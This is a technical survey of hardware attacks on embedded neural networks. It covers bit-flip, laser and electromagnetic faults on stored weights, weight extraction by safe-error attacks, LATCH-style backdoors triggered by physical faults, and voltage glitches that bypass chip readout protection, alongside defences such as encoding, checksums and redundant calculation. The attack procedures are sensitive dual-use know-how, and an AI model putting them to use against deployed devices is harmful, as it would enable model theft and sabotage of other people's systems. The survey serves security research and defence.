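On a two-layer network for handwritten digits, two versions per layer cut the second layer's highest score from 312 to 101. With eight versions trained to differ much more, most of that layer's measurements fell below 4.5. But the researchers used 100,000 traces for the first comparison and only 20,000 for the second. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so the same leak would score more than twice as high with 100,000, and an attacker who keeps recording will eventually detect it.

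The main drawback is slower inference. When the researchers protected only the first two layers of an EfficientNet variant, using three versions of each layer, each run took more than three times as long. The model grew by 4%, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1%.

The defence doesn't protect inputs. In the digit network, using two versions of each layer lowered the first layer's score only from 155 to 152, because most of that layer's leakage depends on the picture, not the weights. An attack like the one from Karlsruhe would probably still work.

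## Corrupting stored weights, and why the number format matters

An attacker who can disturb a chip's memory can change a network's weights without knowing what they are. The damage from one flipped bit depends on which bit it is and on the number format.

In a layer with a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, the chip stores a weight of 0.10 as the integer 5, which is 00000101 in binary. In two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into 5 − 128 = −123, so the weight changes from 0.10 to −2.46. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4, and the weight becomes 0.08. No single flip can change a weight in this layer by more than 2.56, which is about half the range the format covers.

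A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight bits for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m. Its value is

(−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(e − 127)

A weight of 0.1 is stored with an exponent of 123, which gives 1.6 × 2^−4. Flipping the exponent's top bit adds 128 to it, so the weight becomes 1.6 × 2^124, or about 3.4 × 10^37. If all eight exponent bits are 1, the number is either infinite or NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an invalid result such as zero divided by zero.

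### One pulse, four number formats

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) tested how much the number format matters. They stored the weights of four image classifiers as 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and as 8-bit and 4-bit integers, then disturbed the memory with electromagnetic pulses. These pulses induce a brief voltage in a chip's wiring and can work through its package.

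The memory chip held 4 megabytes, less than most of the networks needed, so the researchers cut each network into segments, wrote one segment to the chip, fired a single pulse and read the data back. They put the damaged segment into an otherwise intact network and used a separate computer to run it on 4,096 pictures from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They tested 352 damaged networks this way.

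A pulse flipped between 6% and 7.5% of the bits on average, whatever the number format, which is at least two million bits in a full segment. The table shows the accuracy of some of the networks after one pulse, depending on which part it hit.

| Network and format | Segments | Undamaged | First layers hit | Middle hit | Last layers hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 127 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
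| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 64 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 32 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 16 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 7 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 3 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |

A single pulse reduced almost every floating-point network to about the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing. The exception in the table is the last segment of the 16-bit VGG-11, which was only 1.4 megabytes long.

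Invalid values explain much of the collapse. In the 32-bit networks, about 1.3% of the weights in a segment, or roughly 13,000, became NaN (not a number). Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so one such weight makes its neuron's output NaN. The next layer uses that output in its own sums, and the invalid values soon spread through the network. Other weights stayed valid but grew to around 10^38, far larger than anything else in a neuron's sum. An 8-bit integer weight can't become NaN or grow that large, because all 256 of its bit patterns stand for ordinary values within the layer's range.

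Breier and colleagues also found that the pulse turned many bytes into all 1s or nearly all 1s. In two's complement, eight 1s represent −1, not the maximum integer weight that they describe. The pulse therefore moved many integer weights close to zero, which networks usually tolerate well. A memory chip that fails in a different pattern might harm integer networks more.

The researchers emphasise the 8-bit VGG-11's accuracy of about 70%, but that figure applies only when the pulse misses the first and last layers. It also depends heavily on one layer with about 103 million weights, which takes up 98 megabytes at eight bits. One pulse reaches about 4% of that layer and corrupts roughly 0.6% of its weights. The layer's size can't be the only reason for the result, since the 32-bit version is four times as large and that network still failed. The ResNets have no layer this large, and their 8-bit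 versions did badly unless the pulse hit the end of the network.

Four-bit storage was less robust than 8-bit storage. Two 4-bit weights share each byte, so one corrupted byte damages both, and a segment of the same size contains twice as much of the network.

A network small enough for a microcontroller would fit into a single segment, so a pulse like this would probably hit its first layer too. This is consistent with an experiment described by Breier and colleagues, in which Goswami, Chetry and colleagues (2025) fired electromagnetic pulses at a TinyML board while it was loading 8-bit weights. Lightweight models lost up to 40% of their accuracy, while larger ones did better.

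### How a search finds the worst bits

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs far fewer of them. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, developed an algorithm that looks for the most damaging ones. Like the gradient attacks on images, it uses the slope of the network's error L, but for each stored bit instead of each pixel. For bit number i of a weight w in a layer with scale S, the slope is

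∂L/∂bᵢ = ± S · 2^i · ∂L/∂w

with a minus sign for the top bit only. The lowest bit is number 0 and the top bit is number 7, so the top bit's slope is 128 times as steep.

Suppose the error rises by 0.5 for every 1.0 that the example weight falls. Setting the weight's top bit to 1 lowers it by 2.56, which should raise the error by 1.28. Clearing the lowest bit lowers the weight by 0.02, which should raise the error by only 0.01.

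These predictions assume a straight line, and that assumption is unreliable for a change as large as 2.56, so the algorithm checks them. In each layer, it flips the bit with the steepest slope, measures the error on a small sample of images and flips the bit back. Once it has tried every layer, it keeps the flip that raised the error most, recalculates the slopes and starts again.

An 8-bit ResNet-18 has 93.5 million bits, and flipping a median of 13 of them reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.5% to below 0.2%. ResNet-50 took 11 flips and AlexNet took 17. On CIFAR-10, networks with 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit weights mostly failed after fewer than 20 flips, and none of the three precisions was clearly safer.

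When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in the same 8-bit ResNet-18, it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In the floating-point version, flipping just the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight ruined the network.

The 13 flips did more damage than the two million that VGG-11 survived because most bits in an integer network hardly matter. Seven out of eight bits are not the top bit of their weight, and few weights are important on their own. A random flip in ResNet-18 has about a one in seven million chance of hitting one of the 13 bits that the search chose. The pulse worked without targeting particular bits because it damaged so much of the ResNet at once, while the largest layer of VGG-11 could absorb the same number of flips. Integer weights protect a network well against a few accidental errors but poorly against someone who knows the weights and can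 pick the bits.

Both studies found the first layers most fragile. On a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues reduced accuracy to 10% with 20 bit flips in the first layer, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. An error in an early layer passes through every later layer and tends to grow.

The search needs the complete model and a sample of one or two hundred images, but no training data. It also assumes that the attacker can flip any bit, and Rakin and colleagues only simulated the flips. They had Rowhammer in mind, which disturbs one row of memory by reading neighbouring rows very often, but it can't flip every bit. The search in *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore skips any bit that the victim's memory can't flip in the required direction.

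### Random flips that build up on a microcontroller

Random flips happen without an attacker, for instance when radiation strikes a satellite's memory. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) simulated such flips on a real Cortex-M3 microcontroller. Their tool flips a random bit in one layer, runs the network on a set of test pictures and keeps adding flips until an answer changes. They tested three networks that classified satellite images and had between 840 and 3,744 weights.

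The first layers again failed soonest. Surprisingly, most silent errors, meaning wrong answers with no other sign of trouble, involved low-order bits. Guimarães and colleagues explain that flips in the top bit tended to crash the program, which made those errors noticeable. The method may also exaggerate the role of low-order bits, because the tool logs every flip accumulated by the time an answer changes, including harmless ones.

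They also compared two ways to store 4-bit weights. This processor reads memory in whole bytes, so a weight can either have a byte to itself or share one with another weight. Sharing halves the memory, but the networks then failed after fewer flips because almost every flip hit a bit that was in use. The comparison measured how many flips the networks survived rather than how long they would last. Weights with a byte each take up twice as much memory, so they would collect radiation errors about twice as fast, and much of their advantage could disappear in orbit.

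### Laser faults in flash memory

Microcontrollers usually keep their weights in flash, which Rowhammer doesn't affect, but a laser can disturb flash with great precision. A flash cell stores a bit as electric charge. To read it, the chip compares the current through the cell with a reference and treats a higher current as a 1. Laser light adds a little current, which can make a stored 0 read as 1 but not a stored 1 read as 0. The stored charge doesn't change, so the next read without the laser is correct.

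In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues used a laser to change individual bits in the memory of a Cortex-M3. Moving the laser along one axis of the memory let them target each of the 32 bits in a word in turn. They could turn 0s into 1s but never the reverse. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* reports single-bit faults in chips from two manufacturers, even when the laser spot was far wider than a memory transistor.

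Setting the top bit turns the weight 5 into −123 but does nothing to a weight that is already negative. The laser stays in one place during a run, and each 32-bit word holds four 8-bit weights, so a laser aimed at one bit can reach only every fourth weight. A second laser spot lets the attacker reach half of the weights.

*Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont, Hector and colleagues, 2023) adapted the bit search to these limits. The target was a digit classifier with 620 weights and biases and 92% accuracy. A simulation picked the 20 most damaging bits within the laser's reach, and the researchers fired only when the chip was reading those weights. Five faults cut accuracy to 39% and ten cut it to 25%, but further faults made no difference. The results on the chip closely matched the simulation, so an attacker can do most of the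 planning on a PC.

The researchers gave themselves the advantages of a security evaluator. They knew the whole model, milled away the chip's packaging and added a signal to the program to synchronise the laser. Laser equipment is also expensive, and its main users are security testing laboratories.

### Recovering weights by setting bits

A fault that can only turn 0 into 1 can also reveal the bit's original value. If the network's output changes, the bit was 0. If the output stays the same, the bit was already 1 or the change was too small to matter for that input. Cryptographers call this a safe-error attack and have used it to extract secret keys. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues used it to extract 8-bit weights in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (2023).

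Their attacker knows the network's structure, can see its scores and has less than a tenth of the training data. How much the attacker learns depends heavily on the choice of inputs. When the network is certain, it gives one class the maximum score of 127 and the others 0, and most changes to a weight don't change these scores. In the CIFAR-10 network, inputs that split the score between classes revealed 33 times as many bits on average.

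Random noise didn't produce split scores on that network, so Hector and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random images, mostly keeps those whose scores come closest to a chosen split, and combines and alters them to make new ones.

One recovered bit can also reveal others. For example, the integer 125 is 01111101 in binary. If setting the second-lowest bit to 1 changes the output, that bit was 0. Changing a higher bit from 0 to 1 would alter the weight even more, so any higher bit that had no effect when set was presumably already 1. This inference was wrong for less than 1% of the bits recovered this way.

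In simulation, the researchers used 1,500 inputs to recover about 90% of the top bits. A copy with these bits and random values for the rest classified only 26% of pictures correctly. They then trained the copy on 8% of the original training data, keeping each weight within the range its known bits allowed. If the top two bits are 0, for example, the stored integer must lie between 0 and 63.

| Top bits recovered | Copy's accuracy | Same answer as the original | Original's accuracy on adversarial images made with the copy |
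|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.7% | 34.8% |
| 80% | 69.4% | 77.0% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 75.3% | 85.6% | 1.8% |

The original model was 79.4% accurate, and adversarial images made directly on it cut this to 0.4%. The best copy is therefore almost as useful as the original for preparing such attacks.

Hector and colleagues also tried the attack with a laser on a Cortex-M3 running a much smaller digit network. They recovered 90% of the top bits with 15 inputs in about three hours, again with a synchronisation signal. Speed is the main obstacle for larger networks, because the attack needs a separate run for each combination of bit and input. Testing every bit of the CIFAR-10 network with all 1,500 inputs would require more than 80 million runs, which would take over four months at the same speed. An attacker can shorten this by testing only the top bits and skipping those already known.

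An earlier method, *SNIFF* (2020), calculates exact weights from faults that flip signs. Hector and colleagues point out that it recovers only the last layer and assumes the attacker knows all the other layers, for example when a company adds its own final layer to a public network.

### Encoding, checksums and spare copies

In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) simulated 7,500 bit-flip attacks and found that about 71% of the changes to 4-bit weights and 80% of those to 8-bit weights involved the top bit. Their defence stores each weight as a longer codeword. Normally, the 4-bit integer 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so one flip turns 5 into −3. In their seven-bit code, 5 is 0101110 and −3 is 1010001, so the attacker has to flip all seven bits to make the same change.

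With a 12-bit code for 8-bit weights, the average number of flips needed to ruin a small ResNet rose from 19 to 223. Velčický and colleagues calculated this increase by translating attacks planned against the unprotected network, but an attacker who knows the code can plan a better attack. The seven-bit code, for example, guarantees only that changing one valid codeword into another takes at least three flips. Turning 5 into −8, which is stored as 1111111, takes only three flips and changes the weight more than turning it into −3.

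It also lets the software detect corruption, because one or two bit flips in a codeword always produce an invalid codeword. Heavy random damage would almost certainly produce some invalid codewords too.

The 12-bit code needs 50% more memory, and the codes for 4-bit weights need between 75% and 125% more. This uses up much of the memory that quantization saved. Decoding before every run added about 37% to the running time on a PC, though the device could decode less often.

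Velčický and colleagues also compare their method with several others, some of which only detect an attack.

| Defence | How it works | Reported benefit | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Checks a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights | Detects 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18 | Under 1% more computation and 5.6 kilobytes |
| HASHTAG | Compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, with the original | Detects all attacks on ResNet-18 | 0.01% more computation and 1.8 kilobytes |
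| Aegis | Ends each run at a randomly chosen layer | Cuts attack success by a factor of 5 to 10 | More than three times the memory for small networks |
| RA-BNN | Retrains the network with one-bit weights | Attack needs over 125 times as many flips | Full retraining and a model four times the size of an ordinary one-bit network |

Checksums need by far the fewest resources of these defenses on a microcontroller, but an attacker who can also change the stored checksum can defeat them, so the checksum has to be in protected memory. A laser fault in flash leaves the stored weights intact, so a check at startup won't detect it. The software would have to check the values it uses in the calculation.

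A device that detects damaged weights in working memory can reload them from flash. Doing this constantly takes time and energy, so Guimarães and colleagues plan to reload only the most sensitive layers. Selective redundancy also protects only part of a network. Guillemé and colleagues (2025) do this with hardware that compares several results and takes a vote. Breier and colleagues report that this improved fault tolerance by about 96% in Guillemé and colleagues' simulations. Voting usually takes three copies, so the overhead depends on how much of the network it covers.

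Hector and colleagues suggest adding a little randomness to make extraction harder. Multiplying the outputs of one layer by random factors between 0.9 and 1 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The scores then vary from run to run, so a changed score no longer proves that the fault had an effect. An attacker can average out the variation, but that would take at least 1,000 faults for each input.

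Training a network to withstand bit flips has been less successful. Rakin and colleagues trained one with a damaging flip in every batch of images, but the attack's search still found other damaging flips among the network's 93 million bits. Most of the evidence for the other defences comes from simulation too. In 2023, Dumont and colleagues knew of no defence designed against the Bit-Flip Attack that anyone had tested with real faults.

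## Disturbing a microcontroller in mid-calculation to trigger a backdoor

A fault during a calculation can also produce a wrong answer, even when every stored weight is correct. The next calculation is usually normal, so the fault leaves little evidence. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) combines such faults with a backdoor in an attack called LATCH. The backdoored network behaves normally until someone disturbs the chip in a particular way, and then it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance.

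### Skipped instructions and wrong values

At each tick of its clock, a processor stores the values its circuits have just produced. A dip in the supply voltage slows the circuits, and an irregular clock gives them less time, so the processor may store a value before it is ready. *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes voltage and clock faults to this cause, and probably electromagnetic ones too.

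The wrong value can be data or an instruction. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) reports that electromagnetic pulses corrupted instructions on their way to a Cortex-M3 processor. If the corrupted instruction has no effect that matters to the program, the result is the same as if the processor had skipped the original instruction.

*DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) first demonstrated this kind of attack on a neural network, using a laser on an 8-bit microcontroller. When a sum was positive, the ReLU code jumped over the instructions that set the output to zero. The laser made the chip skip that jump, so the output became zero. For sigmoid, the laser made the chip skip the instruction that reverses the input's sign, which turned an output of 0.9 into 0.1.

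Each of these faults affects only one neuron. In simulations on a larger digit-recognition network, an attacker had to disturb at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer to succeed more than half the time, or three-quarters if those neurons used ReLU.

Faults in a loop do more damage. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) attacked an 8-bit network that classifies pictures of clothing on a Cortex-M4. Its first layer runs a loop once for each of 32 filters, and skipping the jump back to the start ends the loop early. Losing almost half the filters this way hardly affected accuracy. But when the loop ended at the beginning, the memory still held the layer's results for the previous picture, so the network repeated its previous answer. A face-recognition lock attacked this way might admit an intruder straight after an authorised person.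 Clearing the memory between runs prevents this.

Gaine and colleagues also disturbed the loading of a single neuron's bias. Accuracy fell from 77% to between 26% and 41% with a laser, and to between 35% and 56% with electromagnetic pulses. When they disturbed one of the biases, the network classified about half of the 100 test pictures as "T-shirt". That falls well short of their conclusion that an attacker can easily force a prediction.

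The final classification step gives an attacker more control. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, used an irregular clock signal to end the softmax loop early on a Cortex-M4. Softmax takes the exponential of each class's score and divides it by the total of all the exponentials. Suppose the scores are 1, 3 and 2. The exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4, so the probabilities are 9%, 67% and 24%. If the loop stops after the first class, the other two exponentials stay at zero, the total is 2.7, and the first class gets 100%, as it would for any picture.

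A program can catch this fault by counting how many times the loop ran. Hommes and colleagues also mention checking that the probabilities add up to one, but that would miss this fault because 100%, 0% and 0% still add up to one.

In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) used a single clock glitch to make a neural network on an FPGA give a wrong answer of their choice. The glitch occurred during the last step, which picks the class with the highest score.

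### Pulses against the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2

An attacker can cause faults without knowing the code, but then has little control over the result. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues fired bursts of pulses at Intel's plug-in accelerator while it classified handwritten digits. They report that 21% of injections caused a wrong classification, 32% caused a system error and 47% had no useful effect. These figures come from 100 repetitions with settings that had already worked in a search of ten million injections, so an attacker starting from scratch would have a far lower success rate.

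In some of the successful faults, values of around −2 in one layer jumped to more than 2,000. These values dominated the later sums, and the network gave a wrong answer with near-total confidence, though the attacker could not choose which wrong answer.

In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested larger networks on the same model of stick. They ran 256 single-pulse trials for each row of the table, all at one sensitive spot on the chip.

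| Network | When the pulse struck | No measurable effect | Small change in accuracy | Lasting collapse | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | While classifying | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | While classifying | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | While classifying | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
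| VGG-11 | While idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

After a lasting collapse, accuracy stayed below 5% until someone reloaded the model, and the stick kept returning answers without reporting an error. The pulse must have damaged something that stays in memory, such as the weights, the program or its settings, but the researchers couldn't tell which. The high rates also depend on where the pulse hits. When the researchers fired at 2,750 random positions while the stick was idle, only three pulses caused a collapse. All the results come from a single stick.

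Checking the model only when it loads isn't enough, because a pulse can damage it while it sits in memory. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly classifying a few pictures with known answers and reloading the model if an answer changes. A timer can catch crashes. Small errors are harder to notice and may require several accelerators that vote on the answer.

### Training a network to respond to a fault

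In most of these attacks, the attacker has to accept whatever wrong answer the fault produces. In LATCH, the attacker first finds out what a fault does, then prepares a network with a backdoor that the fault triggers. *DeepBaR* (2024) also combines faults with backdoors, but it uses the faults to plant the backdoor, by skipping ReLU instructions during training.

The attacker begins with a copy of the target chip running the same software. They disturb the copy repeatedly and compare each layer's output, called a feature map, with its normal output. The ideal fault changes a single byte to the same unusual value every time. Hommes and colleagues found a fault on a Cortex-M4 that set one byte of a feature map to 127, the highest possible value.

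They traced this fault to one of the paired multiply-and-add instructions that CMSIS-NN uses on this chip. In a simulation, skipping that instruction also produced 127, while skipping the instructions just before or after it gave different values.

Some faults corrupt an instruction's result instead of making the chip skip the instruction. When the researchers disturbed the chip as it loaded a pixel, the register held 0 afterwards. A skipped load would have left the previous pixel in the register.

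The attacker then plants the backdoor during training. Hommes and colleagues overwrote the chosen activation with the faulty value for 10% of the training pictures and changed their labels to class 7. The network learned to associate that value with class 7, whatever the picture showed.

They also planted the backdoor in a finished 8-bit network without training data. They edited some weights in the later layers to form a path from the chosen byte to the score for class 7. A value of 127 at the start of the path outweighs everything else. In normal use, the byte stays low and the path has little effect.

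Finally, the attacker disturbs the victim's chip at the right moment. The table gives the share of attempts that caused the intended change.

| Where the fault strikes | Pictures | How the backdoor was planted | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, while the chip copies it | Digits | Training | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolutional layer | Digits | Training | 20.2% | 99.9% |
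| Second convolutional layer | Digits | Training and edited weights | 17.8% | 100% |
| One multiplication in the second layer | Digits | Edited weights | 13.0% | not run |
| Second convolutional layer | CIFAR-10 | Edited weights | 5.8% | 100% |

The backdoor worked every time the fault caused the intended change, so Hommes and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100%, but that figure leaves out the failed faults. An attacker using pulses against the CIFAR-10 network would need about 17 attempts on average, each during a new run of the network. For the single multiplication, the median was six attempts and the slowest cases took about 40. The need for repeated attempts is a small obstacle if a camera classifies several frames a second, but a bigger one if the attacker has to change one particular decision.

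The voltage glitches were more reliable in the convolutional layers, but those tests used a board designed for fault experiments, whereas the pulse tests used an ordinary, unmodified development board.

When no fault was injected, the digit networks with trained backdoors classified 99.3% to 99.4% of pictures correctly, and the one with edited weights classified 97.4% correctly. The CIFAR-10 networks used in the detector tests scored between 80.0% and 84.4%.

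The attack on the input is the least convincing. For the pulse version, the researchers inserted idle instructions into the code that copies the picture. The disturbed register then held 191, one of the two bytes that encode an idle instruction. A real product probably wouldn't have idle instructions there. The backdoor also responds to the pixel's value however it arises, so a picture with a bright pixel in the right place could trigger it without any fault.

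### What backdoor detectors found

Hommes and colleagues tried four detectors. Three of them, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS, were also used in the tests of quantization backdoors. The fourth, activation clustering, groups pictures by the activations they produce in order to separate poisoned training examples from clean ones.

| Location of the trigger | Detectors that found it, digits | Detectors that found it, CIFAR-10 |
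|---|---|---|
| Input pixel | 4 of 4 | 3 or 4 of 4 |
| First convolutional layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

(The individual results for the CIFAR-10 pixel trigger show three detections, but the total beneath them says four.)

Neural Cleanse searches for a patch in the image, so it can find a first-layer trigger only if some patch has the same effect as the fault. For faults deeper in the network, there may be no such patch. ABS also tries to reconstruct a trigger in the image, although its stimulation of individual neurons seems closer to what is needed.

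The researchers then adapted STRIP by causing the fault during its tests. The adapted version detected the backdoor almost perfectly, but it also rejected nearly every clean picture because the fault sends clean pictures to class 7 as well. It is therefore useless for screening pictures on a working device.

It could still be useful before a product is released. A tester could set one activation at a time to its maximum and look for any that produces the same answer for every picture. This would take many runs, but a PC could do them. Hommes and colleagues believe that a better adaptive detector is possible and leave its design to future work.

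Someone who inspected the model file could probably also find the version with edited weights, even without knowing anything about the fault. That version replaces whole filters with zeros and a single weight of 127, a pattern that training is unlikely to produce.

### When an attacker would need both

LATCH requires a poisoned model and physical access to the device while it is running. Attackers with only one of these often have easier options.

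Someone who controls the model can plant a backdoor that works without anyone opening the device. A pattern in front of the camera can trigger an ordinary backdoor. Another kind appears only after quantization. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes a third, which exploits tiny differences in how devices do arithmetic. The model misclassifies selected inputs only on the type of hardware the victim uses in production, so an investigator who tests them on a development machine sees nothing wrong.

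Someone with physical access can attack the softmax loop of an unmodified network, but they may not need to inject a fault. If a device reports a detection by raising the voltage on one pin, an attacker who has opened the case can change that voltage directly. Similarly, according to the 2018 laser study, altering the input data is normally easier than injecting a precise fault with expensive equipment.

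LATCH is most useful against a device that is otherwise well protected. For example, an inspection camera might store every picture and sign every result with a key that never leaves the chip, and the buyer might have scanned the model for backdoors triggered by pictures. A dishonest supplier with an accomplice on site could still use LATCH to get a false result with a valid signature, and the stored picture would show nothing unusual. But the attacker has to choose the false result when planting the backdoor and can't change it at the time of the attack.

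The supplier also needs to know a lot about the finished product, because the effect of a fault depends on the compiled code. A different compiler or a software update could change the faulty value or move it to another byte. Editing the weights in the finished program avoids some of this uncertainty, but an attacker who can do that could often add malicious code instead.

Timing is another difficulty. Hommes and colleagues added a signal to the program that marked the start of the target operation, which a real product wouldn't provide. Lee and colleagues didn't need one because they compared the chip's power use with a recorded pattern, but they targeted the softmax loop near the end of the run. Finding one multiplication among thousands of similar ones would be harder. The researchers controlled the equipment in all of these experiments.

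### Calculating twice with random numbers

Many simple checks would miss LATCH. A value of 127 is valid, so a range check accepts it. The fault is gone by the next run, so the network gives the right answer for a reference picture, and the weights match their checksum.

Hommes and colleagues tested a defence called randomized self-reduction, which does each sensitive calculation twice in different ways and compares the results. For an input a, a weight b and a random number r, it uses the fact that

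a × b = (a + r) × b − r × b

With an input of 3, a weight of 42 and a random number of 10, the chip calculates 13 × 42 − 10 × 42 = 546 − 420 = 126. It then repeats the calculation with another random number, such as 5, and gets 8 × 42 − 5 × 42 = 126 again. A fault in one of the two calculations will usually make the results differ, and the program can then stop.

The researchers protected the code that copies the picture with the check and fired 500 pulses at the microcontroller. The check detected a fault in 21.4% of the attempts. No attack succeeded, so the true success rate for that one setting is probably below 0.6%.

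Two faults can defeat the check, for example by making both results wrong in the same way. In a simulation of the protected multiplication, Hommes and colleagues found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to get past it. Their pulse generator recovered too slowly to inject the second fault in time, but faster ones exist. *Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports that electromagnetic fault injection can skip several consecutive instructions, which is a concern when the two calculations are next to each other in the program.

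The extra computation is a bigger problem for a microcontroller. The protected multiplication takes ten instructions instead of one, so the network would run about ten times slower. Protecting only one layer would save time, but an attacker who knew this could plant the backdoor in another layer.

Running the whole network twice and comparing the answers would only double the running time. If a pulse works 13% of the time, the chance of two independent successes in a row is about 1.7%. But the second run would offer almost no protection against a voltage glitch that works nearly every time.

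## Voltage glitches that unlock protected chips, from microcontrollers to Nvidia's A100

A voltage glitch can also disable the protection around a network instead of disturbing its calculations. If the supply voltage dips while a chip is starting up, its memory may stay unlocked, and an attacker can then copy the model's exact weights. Researchers have used the same kind of fault to bypass the boot security of an Nvidia chip in Tesla's Autopilot. In November 2026, an engineer used it to turn an Nvidia mining card with 8 GB of memory into something close to an A100, a data-centre accelerator with 80 GB.

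### How a chip locks itself

During development, engineers load programs and look for bugs through a debug port, a set of pins that gives direct access to the chip's memory. Before selling the product, the maker can turn on readout protection, which stops people from reading the flash through this port.

Readout protection covers only flash inside the chip. Many processors load their program from a separate flash chip, which a thief can unsolder and read. Flash encryption protects the separate chip's contents by scrambling them, and the processor decrypts them with a key it stores internally.

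Secure boot controls which programs can run. The developer signs the program with a private key. Each time the chip starts, its permanent boot code checks the signature and stops if it is invalid. Secure boot alone doesn't keep a model secret, because a signed program can still be readable.

These protections need settings and keys that persist without power and that an attacker can't rewrite. Chips often store them in eFuses, which a manufacturer can program only once. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs. In a metal fuse, a strong current melts a tiny wire and breaks the connection. An antifuse instead forms a permanent connection when a high voltage breaks through a thin insulating layer.

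Each fuse usually stores one bit. When the chip starts, a small circuit reads the fuses and copies their values into registers that control the rest of the chip. Suppose a 1 in one of these fuses means the debug port is closed. If the voltage dips while the circuit is reading that fuse, the register may receive a 0. The fuse still holds a 1, but the port stays open until the next restart.

After a failed attempt, the attacker usually only has to restart the chip, so a low success rate is not much of an obstacle. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* that the number of attempts per second matters as much as the success rate. A glitch that works 1% of the time succeeds twice a second at 200 attempts a second, while one that works 10% of the time but allows only three attempts a second succeeds about once every three seconds. Cheap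 tools have also made fault injection available to people without large budgets, according to NCC Group's *There's a hole in your SoC*.

### Copying a microcontroller's flash

Nordic Semiconductor's nRF52 microcontrollers have a readout lock called APPROTECT. *NRF52 Fault Injection to Bypass APPROTECT (CVE-2020-27211)* describes how a glitch early in power-up can disturb the locking process and reopen the debug port long enough to copy the firmware. The weakness was already public, but the write-up comes from a company that stores secrets on this chip in its own product and wanted to know how much effort an attack would take.

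Some Microchip microcontrollers have a similar flaw. A voltage glitch while the flash controller is starting up bypasses their security bit, according to GCVE's *CWE 1247*, a list of products with weak protection against glitches.

Espressif's ESP32, a popular Wi-Fi microcontroller, usually keeps its program in separate flash and offers flash encryption and secure boot. The security firm Raelize used an electromagnetic pulse to make the chip run code of the attacker's choice. Code running on the chip can read the flash after decryption, so the attacker doesn't need the key. Humanativa's *Fault Injection* builds on this attack, which it describes as relying on a chain of weaknesses rather than a single skipped instruction. It investigates whether a voltage glitch could replace the pulse, which would make the attack easier because voltage glitching needs simpler equipment.

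An attacker who wants the model does far better with any of these bypasses than by measuring emissions, because the copied program includes the whole model file.

### Attacks on a chip built to resist them

Raspberry Pi designed its RP2350 microcontroller with secure boot and circuits that detect glitches. In August 2024 it offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the four entries that then succeeded and a fifth attack by Hextree, a firm the company had hired to test the chip. All five attacks require physical access.

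Aedan Cullen's attack made the chip misread its settings. The circuit that reads the settings at start-up also reads a check word close to each important one. If a check word differs from its expected value, that reveals a power fault. But if the memory loses power, it may keep returning the last word it read. Cullen cut its power just after the circuit had read the check word, so the circuit received that word again instead of the settings. Interpreted as settings, its bits allowed debugging and started two processor cores that the chip's fuses had disabled.

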